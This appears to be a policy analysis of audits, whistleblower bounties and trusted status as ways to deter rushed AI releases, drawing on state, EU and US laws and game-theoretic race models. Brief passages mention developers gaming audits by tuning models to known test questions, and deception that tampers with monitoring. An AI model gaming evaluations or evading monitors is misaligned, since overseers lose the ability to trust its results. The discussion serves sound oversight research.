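# Would Audits, Reporting Bounties and Trusted Status Slow Rushed AI Releases? The Mechanisms and the Simulation Evidence

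## The proposed regime and the two predictions about it

Developers of advanced AI models test their own products before release and, in most places, decide for themselves whether the results are good enough. In aviation, outside inspectors check an airline's work, staff have protected channels for reporting faults, and operators with clean records can often expect lighter oversight. Legislators and researchers have proposed similar measures for AI, and some are now law. For example, Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* reports that in June 2025 a working group commissioned by California's governor recommended a government-run system for AI incident reports, similar to those in aviation and healthcare.

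The proposed regime combines outside audits, payments for reporting defects, and better treatment for firms with a good record. Its parts come from real laws and proposals, but none of the laws and bills described below contains all of them. It is meant to stop firms from releasing models before they are ready. People disagree about whether it would do that or would mostly lead firms to hide their problems.

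### One model, from first tests to release

In an invented example, a firm's new model is nearly finished. Testers try 500 times to make it help with a cyberattack, and 12 attempts get past the safeguards. If the standard in force allows fewer failures than that, this weakness is a defect, meaning a property of a system or its safeguards that makes the system's release unsafe by that standard. The engineers want six weeks to repair and retest, but a rival will probably launch in two weeks.

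Even before this point, the firm could have run 50 attempts instead of 500, run none, or asked the testers to report their results orally.

Next is the audit, in which someone outside the firm examines its systems, records or practices against a stated standard. Audits range in depth from reading the firm's documents to rerunning its tests. An auditor who just reads documents will learn of the 12 failures only if the firm wrote them down and handed them over. Under most current schemes, the firm also chooses and pays the auditor. One variant adds an auditor bounty, which the auditor receives only when it catches an unsafe firm.

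Perhaps thirty employees know about the failures by now, and any of them could tell a regulator. A reporting bounty would pay an employee, or an outside researcher, for doing so. Without one, an employee who speaks out tends to lose money. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. (OpenAI backed down after press coverage.) They add that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking, but the dangers that worried him and his colleagues were not yet illegal. A law can offer legal protection, which limits what people lose by reporting, or a bounty, which gives them something to gain, or both.

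The firm might also report a problem to the regulator before anyone else does. A protected self-reporting rule reduces or removes the penalty when the firm or an employee does this, and aviation has long relied on such a system.

Trusted status is lighter treatment, such as fewer audits or reduced liability, that a firm earns with a good record and loses after a violation. With it, our firm might face one audit a year instead of four. If the auditor finds that the firm hid the 12 failures, the firm goes back to four.

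Finally, the firm releases the model, repaired or not. Much then depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that someone finds a defect in the released model and attributes it to the firm.

### Rushed, or merely early

Rushed deployment means putting an AI system into use before the testing and repair that the firm's own evidence or the applicable standard calls for, whether or not the release is ahead of schedule. If the testers had found nothing, finished every required test and cleared the model four months ahead of plan, the release would have been early but not rushed. A launch that slips by a year can still be rushed if the 12 failures are still there.

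The definition needs to judge a firm by both its own evidence and an outside standard. The firm in the example recorded the failures, so it can be faulted on its own evidence. A firm that never ran the test has no evidence calling for a repair, so it can be faulted only under an outside standard that requires the test.

Outside standards are still limited, though. Under Illinois's audit law, discussed below, the auditor will compare a company's conduct with the company's own safety plan, so a firm with an undemanding plan could pass. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, does set a benchmark. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could still apply that test to the same 12 failures and disagree about whether the release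 was rushed.

### The two predictions

The hopeful prediction is deterrence, meaning that firms will make fewer unsafe releases because they expect to be caught and penalised. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind one of California's new audit laws, said at a UN event, "We can put these companies on notice". He said the companies would then know that people who understand the technology will evaluate them, and would build safer products.

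A penalty deters a firm that counts only money from rushing a release if the expected penalty exceeds what the firm gains by not waiting for the repair. Suppose that gain is $10 million and the penalty for releasing a defective system is $100 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the firm releases. If audits and employee reports raise the chance to 20%, the expected penalty becomes $20 million and the firm does better to wait and repair.

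The rival prediction uses the same figures but also lets the firm conceal the defect, meaning it spends effort to make a known defect harder for auditors, employees or outsiders to find or report. Suppose the firm can bring the detection probability back down to 5% by spending $2 million on concealment. Releasing with the defect hidden then has an expected cost of $7 million, less than the $10 million the firm would give up by waiting, so it releases the model on the original date with the defect in it. If the penalty doubles, hiding the defect costs $12 million and waiting is cheaper again. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how cheaply AI firms can lower the chance of detection compared with what the repair would cost them, which nobody has measured well.

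Strategic ignorance is even cheaper. A firm avoids testing, or doesn't record the results, so that it has no known defect to report. Skipping tests also saves weeks, so the regime could make releases faster. Trusted status could speed them up too, because fewer audits mean fewer possible delays. A passed audit may embolden a firm that would otherwise have hesitated to release, particularly if it expects the certificate to help in court.

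People close to the work already worry about some of this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote the state's auditor registry law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in, and that firms may run tests as a performance to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is less sure. He and his colleagues found that organisations tend to do the minimum that complies when an assessment exists to satisfy a law. At a state senate hearing, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This testimony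 comes from people with direct experience, so I'd give it weight as evidence that the pressures exist, but it includes no counts of rushed releases with and without audits.

Both predictions can also be right. One firm may repair its defects while a competitor hides its own, and a single firm may repair the defects that outsiders would easily find while hiding the rest.

### Why a fall in reported defects settles nothing

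It would be natural to introduce the regime, count the defects that come to light, and see whether the number drops. The trouble is that the count mixes two things. If firms release *D* defective systems and each has a detection probability *p*, the expected number that come to light is

*R* = *D* × *p*.

Suppose *R* falls from 40 in the year before the regime to 20 in the year after, and that firms released 100 defective systems in the first year, each with a 40% chance of detection. The fall could mean that firms now release only 50 defective systems and outsiders detect them at the old rate, which is deterrence. It could equally mean that firms still release 100 but have halved the chance of detection. It could even mean that firms now release 125 and the chance of detection is 16%, in which case the regime has increased the number of defective releases even though *R* fell.

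A rise in detected defective releases is also hard to interpret. If the total number of defective releases falls by half, to 50, but bounties raise the detection rate to 90%, the number detected rises to 45, and the regime appears to have failed even though it worked.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing the ground truth, such as how many released systems are actually defective, whether or not anyone reports them. Regulators never see this directly, but a researcher can see it in an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simulated actors follow rules or learn and the researcher observes the overall result. The program records every defect, including those that no simulated auditor finds. The drawback is that the simulated firms can hide things only in ways their designer allowed for.

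### What is law in December 2026

Legislators have made more progress on audits than on any other part of the regime. Some jurisdictions protect reporters, but none of the texts whose terms are confirmed offers them payment or gives a firm fewer audits for a clean record.

| Law or proposal | Status | Requires outside audits | Protects reporters | Pays reporters | Rewards a good record | Maximum penalty |
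|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes, "covered employees" | No | No | $1M per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No; they regulate auditors | No | No | Slightly: a court may weigh an audit | No fine stated; auditor can lose registration |
| California order N-9-26 and the November recommendations | Order signed 18 September; recommendations not law | Recommended | Recommended: add contractors and former employees | None listed | None listed | No fine listed; emergency shutdown |
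| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | No rule of its own | No | No | $1M, then $3M for later violations |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | No yearly duty; the Commission may evaluate a model | Yes | No | Slightly: code-of-practice commitments count when the Commission sets a fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M, whichever is higher |
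| FRONTIER Act (US) | Pending in the House | Yes, yearly | None listed | None listed | None listed | $1M per violation per day; $10M for breaching an emergency order |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Pending in Congress | No | Yes, including contractors and former employees | No | No | No fine stated |

The Illinois entries marked "unconfirmed" need checking against the statute.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals mainly with disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish transparency reports and notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a guide for company lawyers on Mondaq. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.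 Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had restricted which employees qualify for protection.

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate AI auditors. From 2029, anyone in California who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register, and auditors may not review their own earlier work. Above the registered auditors, SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, with state credentials. Neither law requires developers to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, though a legal summary on Mondaq calls the meaning of that phrase unclear. This provision is the closest thing to trusted status in Californian law, but it rewards developers for having been audited, not for having a good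 record.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have gone further by shielding certified developers from tort liability. The essay also reports that SB 813 failed, but the September signing has made that out of date. It adds that Connecticut has created a pilot under which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without exempting them from liability.

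Days after signing, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward the deadlines for both laws. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asked a group of experts what else the law should require. Their report, released on 18 November, recommended making voluntary audits compulsory, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters lists further proposals, under which the state would license auditors, consider assigning them to companies itself, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. State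 assignment is the proposal most relevant to the worry about evaluators who want to be invited back. None of these proposals is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

Illinois has already enacted a compulsory audit, the first in the United States. The founders of an AI assurance company, writing in The Korea Times, point out that the act bars auditors who share a financial interest with the developer but sets up no licence, registry or disciplinary board. They sell this kind of service and would benefit from a larger profession, but the gap they describe is real. Firms that know how to audit have little expertise in frontier models, and many of the laboratories with that expertise have research ties to the developers.

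The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois. It would require yearly compliance audits of developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed IVO with access to unredacted records at any time. Under the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the regulator must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The government could suspend a model only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", and twelve failures in 500 attempts would probably not meet that standard. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed the IVO idea, has asked for powers to make companies close gaps earlier.

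The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is rewriting it, possibly without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The July version would have displaced state laws on the same subjects, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but the new one would displace only weaker laws. OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement but has not endorsed the rest, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

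The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the gap that Kokotajlo's case exposed, because it covers warnings about substantial dangers to the public as well as breaches of law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it is still pending. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts the bill, which offers no reward, with the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report securities fraud.

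The penalties matter as much as the audits. The invented firm stood to gain $10 million by releasing without the repair. The penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million, so the firm would still profit even if detection were certain, leaving aside lawsuits and reputational damage. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is also $1 million, but it applies per day, so the maximum total would exceed the firm's gain on the eleventh day. Under the EU's rules, the maximum fine would be at least €15 million, but the Commission could impose less, and a firm deciding whether to wait six weeks will estimate what it would actually pay.

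## Why competing firms release too early

The invented firm stood to lose $10 million by waiting six weeks for a repair, mostly because a rival was about to launch. Without the rival, it would lose little more than six weeks of sales, and a smaller penalty would be enough to make it wait. Several economists and game theorists have modelled how much difference a rival makes. They chose their numbers for illustration, so their models can show whether competition makes a firm release earlier or later, and why, but not how strongly it affects real AI companies.

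### A race between careful and careless firms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two firms racing to dominate a field of AI. A firm that follows every safety procedure finishes in *W* rounds. A firm that ignores them works *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize *B*, and firms that finish together share it. Both also earn a little from products sold along the way, and careful firms pay a small safety cost each round. A careless firm risks a disaster that would wipe out its earnings, which it avoids with probability *p*.

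Suppose the prize is $900 million, a careful firm needs 90 weeks, and carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, so a careless firm needs 60. The prize is then worth $10 million per week of careful work or $15 million per week of careless work, and the income along the way is too small to matter. Han and colleagues score firms by their average payoff per round, which here means per week. If the risk of disaster is 50%, one firm can expect the following each week:

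| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | *B*/2*W* = $5M | about $0 |
| Firm is careless | *psB*/*W* = $7.5M | *psB*/2*W* = $3.75M |

Two careful firms do better than two careless ones if *B*/2*W* is greater than *psB*/2*W*, which simplifies to

*p* < 1/*s*.

That doesn't mean firms will be careful. Han and colleagues assume that firms learn by imitation. In their simulated population of 100, a firm compares its payoff with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other. The question is then whether one careless firm is more likely to convert a careful population than one careful firm is to convert a careless one. In a large population, this comes down to adding up each row of the table. Carefulness wins if

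*B*/2*W* + 0 > *psB*/*W* + *psB*/2*W*,

which simplifies to

*p* < 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two firms are jointly better off being careful when *p* is below 2/3, meaning the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%. Imitation makes them careful only when *p* is below 2/9, meaning the risk exceeds about 78%. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, and the 50% risk in the table falls inside it. At that risk, each firm earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so both earn $3.75 million a week instead of the $5 million they could have had.

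The same payoffs imply another threshold, at a risk of about 67%. Above it, a firm whose rival is careful earns more by being careful too. Between 67% and 78%, firms become careless only because a careful firm earns nothing against a careless one, so reliable assurance that the rival will be careful could be enough to prevent it. Below 67%, assurance wouldn't help, because a firm that knew its rival was careful would earn more by cutting corners.

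More competitors make this worse. With five firms, imitation leads firms to be careful only when the risk of disaster is above 94%, although the risk above which they are collectively better off being careful stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one careless firm, and that firm wins the prize. Having some firms start out careful and then copy their rival's choice from the previous round doesn't help much, because by the time they react, the careless firm has a lead that it keeps.

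Later race models add sanctions and auditors, but this one already includes a crude form of monitoring. In each round, a careless firm has some chance of being caught and losing that round's income. In a short race for a large prize, neither threshold depends on this chance. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which the firm loses its income for many rounds after being caught, and the short-race results stayed the same. A few weeks of lost sales are small compared with a $900 million prize. A modest fine after a failed audit would have the same weakness. To change the outcome, a penalty has to put the prize at risk, for example by keeping the product off the market.

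The percentages aren't estimates of acceptable risk. A 33% chance of disaster looks tolerable in this model partly because finishing in 60 weeks instead of 90 counts as a large gain, and partly because only the firms' own payoffs count as welfare. Han and colleagues tested whether the results change if a careless firm's disaster also hurts its careful rival. The thresholds for short races stayed the same, because a careful firm that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. But they left out harm to everyone else. Including it would make carefulness worthwhile for society at much lower risks, which would widen the dilemma zone. The model also has 100 firms that imitate each other, while the frontier AI industry has a handful of leading firms. The finding that carries over is that firms become careful only when the risk is much higher than the level at which being careful would already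 be better for them as a group.

### Choosing a release date

The firms in Han and colleagues' work choose how to develop a system, while the invented firm has nearly finished its model and has to choose when to release it. Economists treat this choice as a pre-emption game, in which each player wants to move just before the other.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, gives a simple account of release timing. A model's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the harm from releasing it falls as quality rises. Because firms discount future income, a firm without competitors improves its model only until waiting longer would add less to the model's value than the delay would take away. In Qi's worked example, where the discount rate is 10% per unit of time, the firm releases at time 2.40,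 when the model has reached 91% of its maximum quality.

When there are two firms, the first to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. If both planned to release at 2.40, each would get half the market, but either could get 70% by releasing slightly earlier. The other firm could then undercut that date, and so on. The undercutting stops at time 0.38, when 70% of the market with a poor product is worth no more than 30% with a good one. Quality at that point is only about 32% of the maximum. Under Qi's formula, a third firm would bring the first release forward to about 0.17.

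Qi writes that both firms release at time 0.38. But in the equation behind that date, the beaten firm waits until 2.40, because it no longer has anyone to beat. Qi treats a cluster of four major model releases in November 2025 as a striking confirmation of the theory, but a game in which the loser waits to finish its product doesn't predict clusters.

In the example, a penalty only partly offsets the pressure to release before a rival. If the regulator charges a tax equal to the harm a release causes, the first release moves from 0.38 to 0.78. A lone firm that paid no tax would wait three times as long. The tax makes a poor product less profitable, but the firm that releases first still gets the larger share of the market.

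Qi prefers a minimum quality standard as the remedy. If firms may not release a model until it reaches the quality that is best for society, none can get ahead by releasing a worse one. But someone has to define and measure that quality, and Qi notes that the EU's effort to write technical standards for AI has faced repeated delays.

Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would backfire. Firms would submit their models earlier to keep their place in the queue, and because the regulator freezes a model during review, the public would get a worse one. But this doesn't follow from Qi's payoffs. The wait postpones both firms' income by the same amount, so it cancels out when a firm compares going first with going second. The firms should still submit at 0.38 and release the same poor product later. Qi accepts that quality would improve if the firms could keep working on their models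 during the wait.

### A penalty that works on one firm and fails on two

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closer to the invented firm's problem because its firms can test for defects. Each of two firms can either release in the first period, or test in the first period and release in the second if the test finds nothing. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays a liability, which may be less than the harm to society, and can then withdraw the product to end the harm. If a firm releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

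This example applies the paper's calculation to invented numbers. Two firms build on the same underlying technology, so their products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 40% chance of being unsafe. Serving the whole market with a safe product is worth $10 million per period. Testing always detects an unsafe product, and a firm with a one-period head start keeps 90% of the market.

A lone firm that releases at once has a 60% chance of earning an extra $10 million and a 40% chance of paying the liability, so it will wait and test if the liability is above $15 million. Suppose the regulator sets the liability at $20 million.

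A penalty that would stop either firm from releasing early if it had no rival can fail when the two compete. If both firms wait, each can expect $3 million. If one releases at once while the other tests, the first can expect $3.4 million and the other $0.6 million. If both release at once, they share the market and the liability, and each can expect $2 million. Each firm therefore does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both release without testing, although both would have earned more if both had waited.

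A larger liability can make both firms wait. Between $21 million and $27 million, each firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait, but will release at once if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute this to "fear of missing out". Above $27 million, both firms will wait whatever they expect the other to do.

In this model, an unsafe product is always detected and the firm always pays the penalty. If the detection probability were 20%, as in the earlier deterrence example, penalties would have to be five times as large for the same effect. A lone firm would wait once the penalty passed $75 million. With two rivals, the penalty would have to exceed $105 million, or $135 million to rule out the fear of missing out.

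Choi and colleagues also calculate that a lone firm's liability should be less than the full harm, because the firm doesn't receive all the benefit of a safe product. If customers gain as much from the product as the firm earns, the right liability is half the harm. In the example, a liability of $20 million would therefore be right if an unsafe release did $40 million of damage, but the two rivals would still release without testing. Because the race causes them to skip testing, Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the first mover's advantage and the industry's reliance on similar technology. Similar technology makes it more likely that both products are safe and compete later, which is when a head start helps. The researchers accept that policymakers may have few ways to make either change, and see this as a reason for direct rules based on risk, such as the EU AI Act.

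### When neither firm wants to go first

The same model can produce the opposite result. If the products share their flaws and testing is unreliable, a firm can learn more from watching its rival's release than from its own tests, while the rival takes the risk of releasing first.

Suppose there is a 62% chance that both products are unsafe, the liability is $10 million, tests catch 72% of unsafe products, and a head start is worth only 60% of the later market. A firm that releases alone can expect to lose about $0.1 million, while its rival learns from the release whether the technology is safe and can expect to make $1.5 million. So neither firm goes first, and each can expect to make about $0.4 million. If both released at once, each could expect to make $0.7 million.

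Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but in this comparison there is too little entry only to maximize the firms' joint profits. When an unsafe product would cause large harm, they find that society is generally best off if neither firm releases in the first period. Waiting for a rival could then protect the public even though it costs the firms money.

Real AI firms may not behave this way. The model requires the head start to be small, but Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think it is large in AI, including data from early users and the cost to customers of switching. The watching firm also has to find out what went wrong, and companies can often keep their failures quiet. Published incident reports would make waiting more attractive by giving rivals more to learn from. Finally, the model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm, which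 is realistic for a system running on the company's own servers but not for one that people have already downloaded.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that firms would slow down if the danger became great enough. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. The firms do not choose a release date.

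When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

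*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about timing. A player deciding when to deploy compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. If a catastrophe would harm it equally whether it leads or follows, the loss cancels out of the comparison, however large it is.

A fine is different because it falls only on the firm that broke the rule, so it doesn't cancel out between competitors. But a fine that a firm pays only after a catastrophe does little to deter the worst ones, because there may be no company left to pay it and no court to collect it. For these risks, the penalty would have to apply to the unsafe release itself, before any harm occurs, so someone would have to find the defect early.

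These models also help explain why a company might ask for rules that bind it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A firm could instead commit publicly to a slower, safer course, and in the model its rivals slow down too if the commitment is credible. But in February 2026, Qi recounts, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. This explanation, from one executive defending a decision, suggests that the company didn't expect rivals to follow, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored a commitment they believed.

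### The cost of slowing a low-risk project

Even if penalties have to be larger in a race, making them very large for every firm could lower payoffs when the risk of disaster is small. In Han and colleagues' short race, if that risk is 10% instead of 50%, two careless firms make $6.75 million a week each, while two careful firms make $5 million each. Forcing both to be careful would therefore cost each about a quarter of its payoff. Han and colleagues call risks below 33% the "innovation zone" and argue that regulation there does harm.

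I'm wary of that label because, as noted above, it ignores people outside the two firms. It treats a 10% chance of a faulty photo filter the same as a 10% chance of a system that helps with cyberattacks. But even counting outsiders, some projects carry so little risk that six weeks of extra testing would do more harm than good, and a rule that treats them like dangerous ones will delay useful products.

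In a long race, firms can even be more careful than is good for them. When the prize is far off, income along the way matters more than speed, and the chance of being found out begins to affect behaviour. Han and colleagues assume that two firms share 4 units of income each round and that being careful costs each firm 1 unit. Without monitoring, carelessness gives the firms a higher joint payoff as long as the risk of disaster is below 50%. Yet firms that start careful and copy their rivals do better than careless ones once the risk passes 25%. Between 25% and 50%, more monitoring would lower the firms' joint payoff, and Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking instead.

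Proposals to slow the race by restricting developers' computing power can also backfire. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the likelihood of a catastrophe changes direction at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that, especially with fewer competitors, a better-funded firm may spend more on safety as well as on capability, so restricting its resources could make the race more dangerous.

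To set a penalty well, a regulator needs to know how risky a particular release is and how close rivals are to launching. The firm that ran the tests knows much more about the risk than the regulator does, and it has a reason to understate that risk if a rival is about to launch.

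## How audits change the decision to release

An audit affects a firm's decision mainly by changing the detection probability. The deterrence condition from the earlier example is that a firm repairs a defect before release if

detection probability × sanction > cost of delay.

Suppose the rival's launch now threatens more of the invented firm's business, so the six-week repair would cost it $30 million, or $5 million a week. The sanction for releasing a defective system is still $100 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected sanction is $10 million and the firm rushes. If audits raise the chance to 40%, the expected sanction is $40 million and the firm repairs first. The expected sanction equals the cost of the repair at 30%, so an audit that raises detection from 10% to 25% finds more defects but doesn't change the firm's decision.

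The condition assumes that a firm pays nothing once it has repaired its model. If auditors also condemn 15% of sound models, a repair lowers the firm's risk of a sanction only from 40% to 15%. The expected saving is $25 million, which is less than the delay costs, so the firm rushes. Careless auditors therefore weaken deterrence by condemning sound models as well as by missing unsound ones.

### Fines and the power to stop a release

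The maximum fines in the new laws can be much smaller than the cost of a delay. California's SB 53 imposes its fullest duties on firms with annual revenue above $500 million. A firm at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the law's maximum fine for a violation. Customers would go on paying for older models during a delay, but even if a six-week delay cost the firm only a tenth of its revenue over those weeks, it would lose about $5.8 million.

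The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day would exceed the loss from the delay on the sixth day, or on the 58th for a firm ten times the size. The EU's maximum fine for a large firm grows with the firm because it is 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. The delay in this example costs 4.2 days' revenue, so the EU's maximum fine would deter the firm if the chance of detection were above 38%.

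A regulator that can hold back a release depends less on the size of the fine. Suppose an auditor examines the invented firm's model before release and finds the defect 40% of the time, and the regulator then holds the model, without fining the firm, until the defect is repaired. The firm will still submit the defective model, because it has a 60% chance of getting through and otherwise loses only the six weeks it would have spent on the repair anyway. But the regulator still stops 40% of such releases, whereas a $1 million fine would stop none.

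The firm will repair before it submits only if the expected cost of failing the audit is higher than the cost of the repair. If a hold costs the firm $5 million a week and the audit has a 40% chance of detecting the problem, the hold would have to last more than 15 weeks. A long hold also takes away the firm's lead over its rival, which a capped fine does not. In Han and colleagues' race model, only a penalty that put the prize at risk could change the outcome.

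Current law provides little power to block a release. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". Illinois will require audits once a year, not before each release, so a defective model could be on sale for months before an auditor examines it.

### What decides whether an auditor finds the defect

An audit's effect depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the system's internal workings and retrain it, which can reveal harmful abilities that ordinary questions miss. Grey-box access gives a partial view of those workings. Outside-the-box access covers related material,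 such as code, training data and the company's own test results.

An auditor with outside-the-box access could read about the invented firm's 12 failures in its records, but one with only black-box access would have to find the weakness again. If each attempt had the testers' 2.4% success rate, 15 attempts would give a 31% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts would give 91%. If the weakness showed up only once in 10,000 attempts, the auditor would need about 3,600 attempts for a 30% chance of seeing it. One success wouldn't prove that the failure rate is above what the standard allows.

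Skill changes these odds, because an expert may succeed with an attack that a novice would never think of. Auditors can also use AI to run far more tests than people could, but an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the system it examines. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from reliability engineering to show how much this matters. If the developer's checks and the auditor's each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the fraction that both miss is

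*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If the developer and the auditor each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of faults escape both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 20% escape, and if they miss exactly the same faults, the auditor adds nothing. Extra AI auditors of the same kind help little, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them is worth less than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, but that figure is an illustration based on assumed values, not a measured detection rate.

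*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also warns that auditors can assess the system they tested correctly and still be wrong about the company. The company's flagship product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. Engineers may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and thieves may be able to copy the model from the company's training systems even if the public product is secure.

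Finally, a company that knows what the auditor will test can prepare for it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could adjust a model's answers to known test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep auditors' questions or train on them without permission. They would add unannounced inspections at the highest level of scrutiny.

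### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditors verify for themselves rather than take on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they can catch | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
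| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of test logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sustained concealment | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
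| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of facilities | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

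The two lower levels work best on careless but honest firms. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which could expose a firm that had reported only its best results. But the auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so these audits would do much less to raise the detection probability for a firm that deliberately hid its 12 failures.

The fees are small compared with the $5 million that each week of delay costs the invented firm. If a three-week audit can begin only when the model is finished, the delay costs the firm $15 million even if the auditor finds nothing. An auditor who follows development from the start could shorten that delay.

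### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

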